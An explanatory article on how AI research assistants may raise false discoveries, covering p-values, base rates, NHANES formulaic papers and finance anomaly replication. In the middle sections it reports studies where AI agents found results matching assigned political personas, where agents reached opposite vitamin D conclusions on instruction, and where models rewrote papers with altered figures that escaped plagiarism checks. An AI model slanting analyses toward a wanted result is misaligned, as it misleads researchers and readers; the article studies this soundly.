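# Automated AI research assistants and the risk of mass-produced false discoveries

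## What a false discovery is, and what AI research assistants do

A false discovery is a claimed effect that does not exist, such as a reported benefit from a drug that does nothing for the disease, or reported predictive power in a stock-market signal that predicts no returns. Research has always produced some of these, because data are noisy and chance patterns can look like real ones. AI research assistants, which are AI systems that do part or all of a study, can now propose hypotheses, analyse data and write papers at very low cost. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, point out that human time and expertise used to limit the number of plausible analyses, which gave reviewers some chance of keeping up. Without that limit, the number of false discoveries will almost certainly increase. Whether their share of published findings also increases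 depends on a few statistical quantities.

### A single test

Suppose a school district draws lots to give a tutoring app to 100 of 200 pupils. At the end of the year, the pupils with the app score 3 points higher on average than the others, on an exam where individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The app may have helped, or the draw may have put slightly stronger pupils in the first group. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the claimed effect does not exist, which here means that the app has no effect on exam scores.

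The researcher first works out the standard error, which is how far apart two such groups typically land by luck alone. With 100 pupils in each group, it is about 1.4 points. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, so here it is about 2.1. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis is true and the researcher fixed the test in advance. A t-statistic of 2.1 gives a p-value of about 0.035. Most fields call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, a cut-off called the significance level. This corresponds to a t-statistic of about 2.

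Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. If the app truly adds 4 points, a trial of this size reaches significance about 80% of the time. If the app adds 2 points, power drops to about 29%, and the district will probably miss a real benefit.

When the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value falls below 0.05 in 5% of datasets, below 0.20 in 20%, and so on. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, stress that this guarantee covers only an analysis chosen without regard to the data. They imagine an analyst who studies the effect of a minimum-wage increase on employment, looks at both teenagers and adults, sees a larger response among teenagers and reports on them. Even if the code is flawless and the analyst states which group the report covers, the p-value will generally be misleading, because the analyst used the same data to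 choose the question and to answer it. This can happen even when the analyst isn't looking for a favourable result.

### Why 0.05 is not a 5% chance of being wrong

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the effect does not exist. Many readers mistake a p-value of 0.05 for a 5% chance that the claim is false. Working out that chance also requires knowing how plausible such claims were to begin with. If no tutoring app ever worked, 5% of trials would still come out significant at the 0.05 level, and every one of those findings would be false.

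The missing quantity is the base rate, the share of tested hypotheses that are true. A fraction of tests equal to one minus the base rate concerns effects that do not exist, and each of these has a chance equal to the significance level of coming out significant anyway. The remaining tests concern real effects, and each succeeds with a probability equal to its power. As shares of all tests, then:

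false positives = (1 − base rate) × significance level

true positives = base rate × power

false discovery rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true positives)

The false discovery rate is the expected share of claimed discoveries that are false. Running ten times as many tests of the same quality produces ten times as many false discoveries but leaves the rate unchanged.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied this reasoning to published research. He calculated the probability that a claimed finding is true, which is one minus the false discovery rate, and showed that it varies widely between kinds of study. In one example, researchers search 100,000 gene variants for links to schizophrenia, of which perhaps ten are real. With 60% power, the study should detect six of the ten, along with about 5,000 unrelated variants. A significant variant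 then has about a 0.12% chance of being a true link, up from 0.01% before the study. By contrast, he estimated that a positive finding from a well-conducted randomised trial of a treatment with an even chance of working is true about 85% of the time.

That 85% already allows for bias. With 80% power and no bias, the formula above gives 94%, so the popular reading of 0.05 is roughly right for well-powered tests of hypotheses that are as likely to be true as false, but badly wrong for hypotheses that are unlikely to be true. Ioannidis defined bias as the proportion of analyses that should not have produced a finding but are reported as findings anyway, through selective reporting or changes to the analysis after the fact. Bias in effect loosens the significance level. If the gene hunters turn 10% of the results that would have been negative into positives, the false hits rise from about 5,000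 to about 14,500, while the true hits barely change.

In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) observed that Ioannidis's reasoning was not new. They agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect, but objected that his proof that most are false had "a degree of circularity", because his model reduced the evidential value of every study so much that none could supply more than modest evidence against a null hypothesis. In his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland* (2007), Ioannidis answered that his equations accept any significance level, and that even without bias, most findings from outside large randomised studies are probably less likely to be true than false.

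Both sides used much the same mathematics, but neither had a measured base rate. Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, had already objected that nobody knows this rate. Later critics, reviewed in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022), found Ioannidis's assumptions about it too pessimistic. Sorting hypotheses into true and false is also somewhat artificial, since real effects come in every size. The formula is more reliable for judging whether a change would raise or lower the false discovery rate than for estimating the rate itself.

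### Other ways for a finding to be wrong

A finding can fail to replicate without being a false discovery. In the tutoring trial, only a difference above about 2.8 points reaches significance. If the app's true benefit is 2 points, every significant positive estimate overstates it by more than a third. The trial would be right that the app helps but wrong about how much. A second trial would probably find a smaller effect and might well miss significance, and an unwary reader would then conclude that the first finding was a false discovery.

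Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, simulated a whole field and found that the average published effect drifts upward when null results drop out of the literature. Small effects are inflated most, while large effects hardly change because few studies of them come out null. Ioannidis (2014), in *How to Make More Published Research True*, wrote of findings that are "false or exaggerated", a wider category than the one in his famous title, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*.

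An effect can also be real and then disappear. Jiacheng Miao, Jonathan Pritchard and James Zou reported that AI agents playing a person with strong views on immigration tended to find results that suited those views. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got nearly the same result. Of 18 agents with an anti-immigration persona, 13 found that immigration significantly reduces support for welfare, and 9 of 19 with a pro-immigration persona found a significant effect the other way. With two newer models, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona. The original finding looks sound for the model it described, but the models have since changed. Something similar can happen in finance, where investors who learn of a pattern may make it disappear by trading on it.

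Fabrication, where someone invents or alters the data, is a separate problem that the formula does not address. According to an editor's note to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology conducted an internal review and declared "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" behind a study the article had discussed. The quoted statement does not call the data fabricated, but a stricter significance threshold would not have helped in either case, because it does not test whether the data are sound.

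### Data mining, p-hacking and HARKing

These are the three usual names for the ways in which honest data yield false discoveries at more than the expected rate.

Data mining means testing many candidate relationships in one dataset and keeping the strongest. The more relationships are tested, the stronger the best one looks by chance alone.

P-hacking is trying different specifications until one gives a statistically significant result, then reporting that one. A specification is a complete set of choices about the sample, variables, controls, model and test. The hypothesis can stay the same while these choices change.

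HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means presenting a hypothesis suggested by the results as if it had come before them. Readers then mistake the pattern that inspired the hypothesis for evidence that confirmed it.

Fa and Culjak showed that changing a specification now takes little effort. They gave two AI agents the same US health survey and opposite instructions. One was to obtain evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer depressive symptoms, and the other was to obtain no correlation. Both had to use defensible methods. The first agent reported a small negative association (p = 0.0006), and the second reported essentially none (p = 0.855). The results conflict less than their p-values and conclusions suggest, because the second agent's confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with its analysis, is wide enough to contain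 the first agent's estimate.

### What AI research assistants do in 2026

In the most modest uses, a researcher asks a chatbot to fix a line of code or tidy a paragraph. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) lists uses for LLMs at nearly every stage of a project, from searching the literature and suggesting hypotheses to interpreting results and revising the manuscript.

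Most AI-assisted data analysis that goes beyond single steps relies on a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes and runs code, and revises its work. Gunsilius and colleagues describe a typical session. The researcher puts the datasets in a folder and states a question, and may give the agent a design to follow or only ask it to find something interesting. The agent inspects the data, runs preliminary analyses, revises them and settles on an estimate to report. When the team set thousands of agents to work on data from a classic minimum-wage study, 94% looked at the data within the first tenth of their steps, and 98% ran some analysis before writing a script to keep. The prompt partly encouraged this, but the textbook p-value requires researchers to choose their analysis before they look at the data.

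Other products and projects combine the stages of research. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) introduced an app that brings together the software packages researchers use most often. At the most automated end, researchers have built systems of several agents that carry out social science research ideas on their own, according to Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026).

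The output still needs checking. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) found that an agent removes almost all failures in which a script crashes or returns incomplete results, but only about half of those in which the script runs and returns a wrong number. These silent errors can produce false claims even without statistical bad luck.

The most cited figures on adoption come from *Coding agents in the social sciences*, a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists by Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers in February and March 2026. Of these, 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share using agents that often was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists, 6% in public health and 4% in education. Among agent users, 97% had the AI write analysis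 code, while only a third of all AI users had ever had it draft prose.

These numbers are probably high for their date, because Anthropic recruited respondents by offering access to its paid accounts, which would attract the curious. But the question covered only command-line tools, so it missed people who use agents through desktop apps. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* (Yang, 2026) reports a much smaller figure from a much narrower measure, which counts only one product. It estimates that in February 2026 about 2.1% of scientists whose profiles on the code-sharing site GitHub link to their researcher IDs used Claude Code, across all fields. Economists and social scientists again had the highest rates, at up to 3.4%.

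In the same Anthropic survey, agent users had posted about 75% more working papers over six months than comparable colleagues, but they had not submitted more papers to journals. They may simply have been more productive to start with, and the survey did not measure the quality of the papers.

Usage logs from the companies that sell the tools cover later in the year. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers some 207,000 research sessions, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) dates to August and September. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of sessions in the Claude app and 48.1% in Claude Code, while ideation and hypothesis generation accounted for only 4.2% and 2.1%. Some idea generation may have occurred in sessions with other labels. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), a study of 1,819 academic users of ChatGPT, Liao,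 Shan and Chatterji report that scientists exploring a new direction often ask the AI to propose what to investigate.

If the logs are a fair guide, researchers have so far used AI mostly for analysis. Flexible analysis loosens the significance level, so this use affects that term of the formula more than the base rate. The base rate would also be affected if researchers began testing AI-generated hypotheses in bulk. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science*, and many said they already had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

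## Does producing more hypotheses raise the share that are false?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. AI makes hypotheses cheap to produce.
2. Cheap hypotheses are on average less likely to be true than the ones researchers used to choose with care.
3. AI also makes analyses cheap, so researchers search harder for a significant result on each hypothesis.
4. Researchers and journals mostly publish the significant results.

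If all four hold, the false discovery rate of the published literature goes up. Making hypotheses easier to produce and test would not raise it by itself, because the rate does not depend on the number of tests. The increase depends on how far the base rate falls and how much the harder searching loosens the significance level.

### The arithmetic

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with 80% power at the 0.05 level. They detect 80 of the true effects, and 45 of the 900 false hypotheses come out significant by chance. Of the 125 findings, 36% are false. Changing one or two of these numbers has very different effects:

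| Scenario | Hypotheses | True findings | False findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% true, one test each | 1,000 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| The same, a hundred times over | 100,000 | 8,000 | 4,500 | 36% |
| 1% true, one test each | 1,000 | 8 | 50 | 86% |
| 10% true, ten independent tries each | 1,000 | 100 | 361 | 78% |
| 1% true, ten independent tries each | 1,000 | 10 | 397 | 98% |

Ten independent tries raise the chance that a false hypothesis yields at least one significant result from 5% to about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). For a true hypothesis, the chance was already 80%, so it can rise only to 100%. False findings therefore increase about eightfold, while true findings increase by at most a quarter.

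Ten independent tries would need roughly ten separate datasets. Ten specifications run on the same data share most of their noise, so their t-statistics tend to rise and fall together. If they were perfectly correlated, ten tries would amount to one, and the false share would return to 36%. With a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of t-statistics, a false hypothesis has about a 13% chance of at least one significant result, and about 56% of findings are false. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 29% and the false share about 72%. Adding or dropping a control variable usually changes the estimate only a little, so it is closer to the 0.9 case. Switching to another outcome or subgroup adds new noise and raises the false share more.

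### What the cost of testing used to do

The usual reason for expecting the base rate to fall is that researchers test their best ideas first. Someone who can run five studies a year picks the five hypotheses she finds most plausible. If she could run five hundred, she would have to include less plausible ones. Suppose a field tests its original 1,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true, and then another 99,000, of which only 1% are true. It ends up with about 870 true findings and 4,950 false ones, so 85% are false. The field has also made more than ten times as many real discoveries as before, and its original findings are as reliable as they were. But readers can't tell which findings came from the original, more plausible hypotheses.

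The political scientist Ryan Briggs (2026) points out in *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* that when theory and testing were expensive, a paper's existence gave readers evidence that its author thought the question "at least worth checking". Once an author can produce a theory and run very many analyses for almost nothing, readers can infer much less from a paper about what its author believes. Briggs expects more papers that have a coherent theory and compelling results but fit the quirks of one dataset and don't reflect the author's honest best guess. In the table's terms, the cost of a study helped keep researchers in the 10% row rather than the 1% row.

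The signal was only as good as the author's intuition, as Briggs acknowledges. It was probably also noisy, since an author might spend a year on a question because a journal would like the answer. Spending so long on a question also had a drawback, because a researcher whose year of work ends in a null result has a stronger motive to try one more specification than one who has lost ten minutes.

The argument also assumes that somebody tests the extra hypotheses. So far AI has made hypotheses easier to produce in most fields but easier to test only in some. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 41% of scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments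 and data collection. He cautions that the 637 respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. A hypothesis cannot become a false discovery until someone tests it, and the size of the backlog doesn't show how many of the hypotheses in it are true. In an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu said that the study did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, although he suspects that many are worth considering.

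A backlog of untested hypotheses may even raise the base rate. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that AI agents will have to choose which candidates to pursue, weighing plausibility, cost and how much a result would reduce uncertainty. A chemist with room for 20 experiments can be choosier with 2,000 candidates than with 40. If her ranking is better than random, a larger share of the hypotheses she tests will be true.

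The danger is greatest where testing a hypothesis takes as little effort as generating one and the result isn't checked afterwards. A search through an existing health survey or price history meets both conditions. Mathematics meets only the first, because a computer can check a finished proof.

### Can AI choose better hypotheses?

One reason for hope is that AI can read far more of the literature than any person. In a March 2026 paper also called *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl treat AI as a better way to search through possible combinations of ideas, which makes scientists more productive. AI can also act as a critic. Liao and colleagues found that scientists developing a specific research question typically bring the idea themselves and ask ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

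There is little direct evidence on whether AI hypotheses are true more or less often than human ones. In the largest relevant study, by Bao and colleagues, 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses that 26 language models had derived from the puzzles in the scientists' own recent preprints. They used several scales, including the probability that a hypothesis was true. Social scientists gave lower probabilities than biologists, chemists or medical researchers did. But the scientists rated only AI-written hypotheses, so the study can't show whether the models' ideas are worse than human ones. The ratings are also only informed guesses, because the hypotheses had not been tested.

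The same study tested whether AI could do the sorting. Bao and colleagues first asked existing models to rate the hypotheses, and the models' scores had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the scientists' scores. The team then trained a model on the human ratings. Shown two hypotheses, it picked the one the scientist had rated as more probable in 67% of cases in both biology and social science, compared with 50% by chance. For comparison, pairs of conference reviewers agreed on which of two submissions was better about 61% of the time.

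A 67% success rate could be enough to cut the share of false findings by about half. If a field in which 10% of hypotheses are true kept only the top-scoring tenth of its candidates, that base rate would rise to about 23%, and the share of false findings would fall from 36% to about 17%. This estimate assumes that the scores follow bell curves and that the model can tell true hypotheses from false ones as well as it predicts scientists' opinions. The second assumption is generous, because nobody has shown that the skill carries over from opinions to facts.

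Scientists' own caution tends to have the same effect. When deciding which AI ideas they would adopt, the scientists in the survey weighted probability more than twice as heavily as novelty. According to Gamble, about half of Codreanu's respondents said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. Safer questions tend to have a higher base rate of true hypotheses, so they produce fewer false discoveries, though researchers who ask only safe questions also learn less from each answer.

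### Harder searching and selective reporting

How AI affects searching depends heavily on its users. Fa and Culjak's experiment shows that an agent will search for a result when someone asks it to, but it doesn't show how often researchers ask.

Selective reporting, on the other hand, was widespread long before language models, and Briggs expects it to continue as long as journals decide what counts. There are some signs that it has got worse. Bao and colleagues classified the abstracts of nearly 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences from 2010 to 2025. On average, 74% of the medical papers and 77% of the social science papers did not claim a null result. That share had been falling, plausibly because of reforms such as preregistration, but it rose again after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

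The timing alone can't show that ChatGPT caused the reversal, and an abstract may lack a null claim because the study had none to report. But the survey part of the study suggests a possible mechanism. The human authors rarely proposed null hypotheses, such as "A has no effect on B", and all 26 models proposed them even less often. Publication bias usually means that researchers find no effect and don't publish the result. If they take their questions from AI, they may never start some of those studies.

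### When the rate falls

Rearranging the formula for the false discovery rate brings the forces on both sides together. If the effective significance level is the chance that a false hypothesis ends up as a reported finding, after all the searching, then:

true findings ÷ false findings = odds that a hypothesis is true × power ÷ effective significance level

The false discovery rate falls if and only if the odds that a tested hypothesis is true, multiplied by statistical power and divided by the significance threshold, go up. In the starting scenario the odds are 1 to 9, so there are 1/9 × 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or about 1.8, true findings for every false one.

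Doubling the base rate from 10% to 20% cuts the share of false findings from 36% to 20%. Higher power helps most where power is low. At a 10% base rate, raising power from 20% to 80% cuts the share from 69% to 36%, but going from 80% to 100% only lowers it to 31%. AI could raise power by assembling larger datasets or measuring outcomes more precisely, but not by analyzing the same 200 pupils faster.

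Dropping weak hypotheses before testing also lowers the share of findings that are false. If an AI screen threw out half of the false hypotheses and a tenth of the true ones, that share would be about 24%. But the screen has to use information other than the data in the final test, such as earlier studies or a known mechanism. An agent that drops hypotheses because they look weak in the test data is still data mining, just at an earlier step.

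Better hypotheses can offset the false discoveries that come from testing each one in more ways. To offset ten independent tries per hypothesis, AI would have to raise the base rate of true hypotheses from 10% to about 42%. If the ten tries had a correlation of 0.9, about 20% would be enough. So an AI research assistant that doubled the share of its user's hypotheses that are true, but ran ten closely related specifications on each and reported the best, would leave the false discovery rate about where it started. Journals could also lower the false discovery rate by demanding stronger evidence as testing gets easier.

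### Signs of mass production

Most of the available evidence concerns volume. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the management journal *Organization Science* received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. The earlier period includes a year of ChatGPT, so the full increase since its release may be larger. The researchers ran the abstracts through an AI-text detector and found that papers with AI writing accounted for nearly all of the growth.

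Editors rejected 70% of the most heavily AI-written submissions without sending them to reviewers, compared with 44% of those with little or no AI writing. They invited revisions of 3% of the first group and 12% of the second. These differences suggest lower quality, but not necessarily false claims, because editors reject papers for many reasons. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared submissions by the same author, the link between AI writing and rejection was no longer statistically significant. Detecting AI writing also doesn't show whether an author used AI for the analysis.

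In health research, much of the growth comes from public datasets that anyone can search. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 data sources and found nine whose paper counts had far exceeded their earlier trends. Those nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, three times as many as in 2022 and 11,577 more than the trend predicted. Genomics papers, the comparison group, grew by a factor of only 1.4. The team selected the nine because they had exceeded their forecasts, so the figures describe the worst-affected datasets, not health research as a whole. Titles also became more alike. For CDC WONDER, a US public health database, the share containing the word "trends" rose from 20% to 69%.

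The best-documented case among the nine is the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, or NHANES. This US survey recruits around 10,000 new people in each two-year cycle and combines interviews with physical examinations and laboratory tests. Its latest release has more than 700 variables, which makes about 245,000 possible pairs. Even if no two variables were related, about 12,000 pairs would be significant at the 0.05 level. Free software packages let researchers download and analyse the data with a few lines of code.

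Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for NHANES papers that linked a single factor to a single health condition. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The team suspects that AI helped produce them, perhaps through paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers who need publications. But ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022, so something else must have started the surge. The software packages and the pressure to publish are plausible causes.

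These counts measure volume, but Suchak and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring how many findings are false. They collected 28 papers that each reported a significant association between depression and some factor, such as blood pressure, muscle mass or vitamin C intake. None of the papers had corrected for the tests in the others. When they treated the 28 associations as tests in one search and applied a multiple testing correction suited to correlated data, only 13 remained significant.

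Some of the other 15 associations may be real, since a weak effect can easily fail a stricter test. The 13 that passed could also be wrong, because the correction deals only with chance. It can't rule out that poverty or illness, say, affects both depression and the factor in question. It also counted only the published associations, so it was too lenient if researchers tried a hundred other factors and dropped the ones that showed nothing.

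The p-values also hint at false discoveries. Of the 28, 13 (46%) lie between 0.02 and 0.05. If all the significant results came from tests of real effects with 80% power, only about 15% would fall in that range, compared with 60% if they all came from tests of nonexistent effects. The observed share is what one would expect from a mixture that includes many false discoveries. But low-powered tests of real effects would also produce more p-values in that range, so the false discovery rate can't be reliably estimated from this pattern.

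Journals have already reacted to the volume. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) reports that similar manuscripts overwhelmed some journals' processes. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that the publishers PLOS and Frontiers announced they would no longer consider studies based solely on NHANES without additional research. Such a rule also turns away sound studies, but it makes a quick search through the survey much less rewarding.

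### Why the number matters even at a constant rate

If a hundredfold increase in research left the false discovery rate at 36%, a reader who picked a finding at random would be no more likely to pick a false one. The increase would still hurt others, because the capacity to check findings does not grow as fast. A field that can replicate 50 findings a year can check 40% of 125 findings but only 0.4% of 12,500. Briggs expects the supply of plausible papers to grow with the power of AI, and replication to grow only as fast as people can collect new data. The number of cited claims that nobody has replicated therefore keeps rising. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question facing policymakers and science funders.

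Repetition can also make a weak claim look strong. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 411 NHANES papers that studied the same factor and outcome in the same population as another paper. The annual number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers within a single year linked the oxidative balance score, an index of diet and lifestyle, to chronic kidney disease. Because these six papers studied largely the same people, they mostly repeat one result, along with whatever chance pattern or bias produced it, whereas six separate samples would have provided convincing replication.

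On vitamin D and depression, the subject of Fa and Culjak's experiment, Maupin and colleagues found three papers reporting that people with less vitamin D in their blood are more likely to be depressed. A more thorough analysis of NHANES data by other researchers found that the association disappears after adjusting for diet quality and access to food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations between them, and the thorough one had two. Someone who judged the question by counting papers or citations would reach the wrong conclusion, and each additional quick paper would make that more likely.

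AI may have made such papers easier to write. Maupin and colleagues had language models rewrite three published NHANES studies with altered figures. Each took about two hours, and none of the rewritten papers crossed the usual warning thresholds of a leading plagiarism checker. The exercise shows that papers can be produced this way, but not how many of the 411 were.

Briggs nonetheless warns against treating research that is easy to produce as spam, because he expects much of it to be good. Automation can also help readers check claims based on surveys that repeat every few years, since software could rerun the original analysis on each new wave with almost no effort. NHANES recruits new participants for every cycle, so software could retest the associations with depression whenever a new cycle measures the same variables. Testing claims that rest on a one-off experiment or months of fieldwork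 would still require someone to collect more data.

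## Return anomalies in finance: how many were false?

Researchers have searched the same record of US share prices for decades and have published hundreds of return anomalies, which are firm characteristics that appear to predict stock returns beyond what a standard risk model explains. Testing one more characteristic on a computer takes very little effort, so finance faced the problem of easily tested hypotheses well before AI research assistants arrived. New returns also arrive every month, so anyone can check how well the old claims have held up. Several teams have done this on a large scale and disagree sharply about the result.

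### How researchers test an anomaly

Suppose a researcher suspects that stocks earn higher returns when they are cheap relative to the company's accounting value. At the start of each month, she ranks all listed stocks by the ratio of accounting value to market value. She buys the cheapest fifth and sells short the most expensive fifth, which means she borrows those shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. Her result for the month is the return on the cheap stocks minus the return on the expensive ones. A general rise or fall in the market largely cancels out because it affects both groups.

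Running this rule over decades of past prices gives a few hundred monthly returns. If the ratio predicts nothing, their average should be close to zero. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2017) built such portfolios for 97 published anomalies and found an average return of 0.58% a month, over original samples that averaged 323 months. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2022) put the average standard error at about 0.20 percentage points a month. An anomaly with that return and standard error would have a t-statistic of 2.9.

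The researcher has other choices too. She can put the same amount into every stock (equal weighting) or more into larger companies (value weighting). She can compare fifths or tenths, and re-sort the stocks monthly or yearly. She can test the raw return or the alpha, which is the part of the return left after allowing for risk. The simplest risk model, the capital asset pricing model, allows only for how strongly a portfolio moves with the market. Much of the disagreement about anomalies comes from these choices.

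### Why finance invites data mining

Nearly everyone who studies US stocks uses the same prices and company accounts. The standard accounting database has more than 200 variables, and Chen and Zimmermann point out that pairing them already gives about 20,000 candidate signals. McLean and Pontiff quote a 1991 warning by the economist Eugene Fama that clever researchers "rummaging for forecasting variables" were sure to find some that looked reliable but were spurious.

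*Replicating Anomalies* (Hou, Xue and Zhang, 2017 working paper; revised version published in 2020) adds two further reasons. Theory gives little guidance on which characteristics should predict returns, so it rules out few candidates. The rewards for a positive result are also large, because it can lead to a publication, a promotion or an investment fund.

They used Ioannidis's formula to estimate what share of findings would be true. Assuming one true hypothesis for every two false ones, 40% power and no bias, the share was 80%. It fell to 49% if bias turned a quarter of would-be negative results into findings, and to 36% if it turned three quarters. The 36% equals the share of anomalies that passed their own tests, but the match adds little support because they chose all the inputs by judgement.

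### The evidence that many anomalies fail

The published version, *Replicating Anomalies* (Hou, Xue and Zhang, 2020), tested 452 anomalies with one procedure. An anomaly passed if its average return had a t-statistic of at least 1.96 in absolute value, and 65% failed. Raising the hurdle to 2.78 to allow for the number of tests increased the failure rate to 82%. Anomalies based on trading frictions, such as how costly a stock is to trade, did worst, with 96% failing at the 1.96 hurdle. Most of the anomalies that passed had much smaller returns than the original studies reported.

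The procedure limits the influence of microcaps, which are companies with a market value below the 20th percentile of the New York Stock Exchange. Hou and colleagues sorted stocks into tenths, using cut-offs from that exchange, and weighted them by market value. Microcaps make up about 60% of US stocks but only 3% of the market's total value, according to the 2017 paper. An equally weighted portfolio of all stocks would therefore put most of its money into companies that hardly matter to the economy and are expensive to trade.

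Fading after publication can't explain most of the failures. In the 2017 paper, 64% of 447 anomalies failed over the full period, and 66% failed over the periods that the original studies had used. *Replicating and Digesting Anomalies in the Chinese A-share Market* reports an even higher failure rate for mainland Chinese shares, 83% of 469 similar variables, but a variable that fails in China could still predict returns in the United States.

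To help separate the effects of luck from those of trading, McLean and Pontiff divided each anomaly's history into the original sample, the gap before publication (56 months on average) and the years after publication. If an anomaly were pure luck, it should vanish when the original sample ends. If investors had mispriced the stocks, it should last until traders learn about it. If the return were a reward for bearing risk, it should survive publication.

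Average returns were 0.58% a month in the original samples, 0.40% between the end of the sample and publication, and 0.26% after publication. McLean and Pontiff compared each anomaly with its own earlier record and estimated that returns fell by 26% before publication and 58% after it. They regard 26% as an upper limit on the effect of data mining, because some traders probably knew of the findings before publication. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to trading on the published research. As evidence, they found that trading in the affected stocks rose after publication and that returns fell further where the stocks were easier to trade.

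The 26% is a fall in average returns, so it doesn't mean that 26% of the anomalies were false. The same fall would occur if about a quarter of them were pure luck and the rest were exactly right, or if all of them were real but overstated. Chen and Zimmermann also note that the estimate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so data mining could account for anywhere from none to nearly half of the original returns.

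### The evidence that most anomalies hold up

Chen and Zimmermann (2020), in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, report that many of the 452 anomalies had never been significant. They traced the 452 back to 240 characteristics. Hou and colleagues had counted many of these several times, with different schedules for re-sorting the stocks. In the original papers, only 118 of the 240 had shown clearly significant returns for this kind of portfolio. When Chen and Zimmermann followed the original methods over the original periods, 117 of the 118 were significant, and the other had a t-statistic of 1.93.

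This was a reproduction, so it could reveal coding errors but not data mining. If someone finds a pattern that arose by chance in thirty years of returns, anyone who runs the same test on the same data will find it too.

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, went further. They built 153 anomalies by one method for 93 countries. They sorted stocks into thirds and weighted them by value, but capped the weight of the largest companies so that no giant dominated a portfolio. For the United States, they then followed the pass rate from Hou and colleagues' 35% through a series of changes:

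| Team | Test on US stocks | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 452 anomalies, raw returns | 35% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Their own portfolios, raw returns | 56% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Only anomalies that were significant in the original studies | 61% |
| Jensen and colleagues | The same anomalies, alphas instead of raw returns | 82% |
| Jensen and colleagues | The same, with a multiple testing correction | 76% |
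| Chen and Zimmermann | 161 clearly significant anomalies, original methods and periods | 98% |

The rise from 35% to 56% combines the effects of new portfolio rules, a longer sample and 15 added anomalies. Switching from raw returns to alphas also changes what is being tested. One well-known theory predicts that buying stocks that move little with the market and selling those that move a lot will earn a positive alpha but a raw return near zero or below. A test of raw returns would count that anomaly as a failure even if the theory were correct.

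Jensen and colleagues preferred a Bayesian model to the usual correction. The model assumes that alphas are zero on average, which pulls every estimate towards zero. But it also uses data on similar anomalies to estimate each one, which makes the estimates more precise. The two effects cancelled out, leaving the pass rate at 82%. The rate was also 82% for a worldwide version of the anomalies and still 77% among the largest fifth of US companies, so the result doesn't depend on microcaps. Kelly and Pedersen also work for AQR Capital Management, an investment firm that may use similar methods, but the team has made its data and code public.

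### Chen's bound

Neither a reproduction nor a pass rate measures the false discovery rate. Chen (2021), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, found a simple way to put an upper limit on it. Suppose researchers test a large number of signals and call those with a t-statistic above 2 in absolute value discoveries. In these terms, the earlier formula becomes:

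false discovery rate = share of false signals that pass × share of all signals that are false ÷ share of all signals that pass

About 5% of false signals pass by luck. Nobody knows what share of all signals are false, but it can't exceed 100%. Putting in 100% gives the bound:

false discovery rate ≤ 5% ÷ share of all signals that pass

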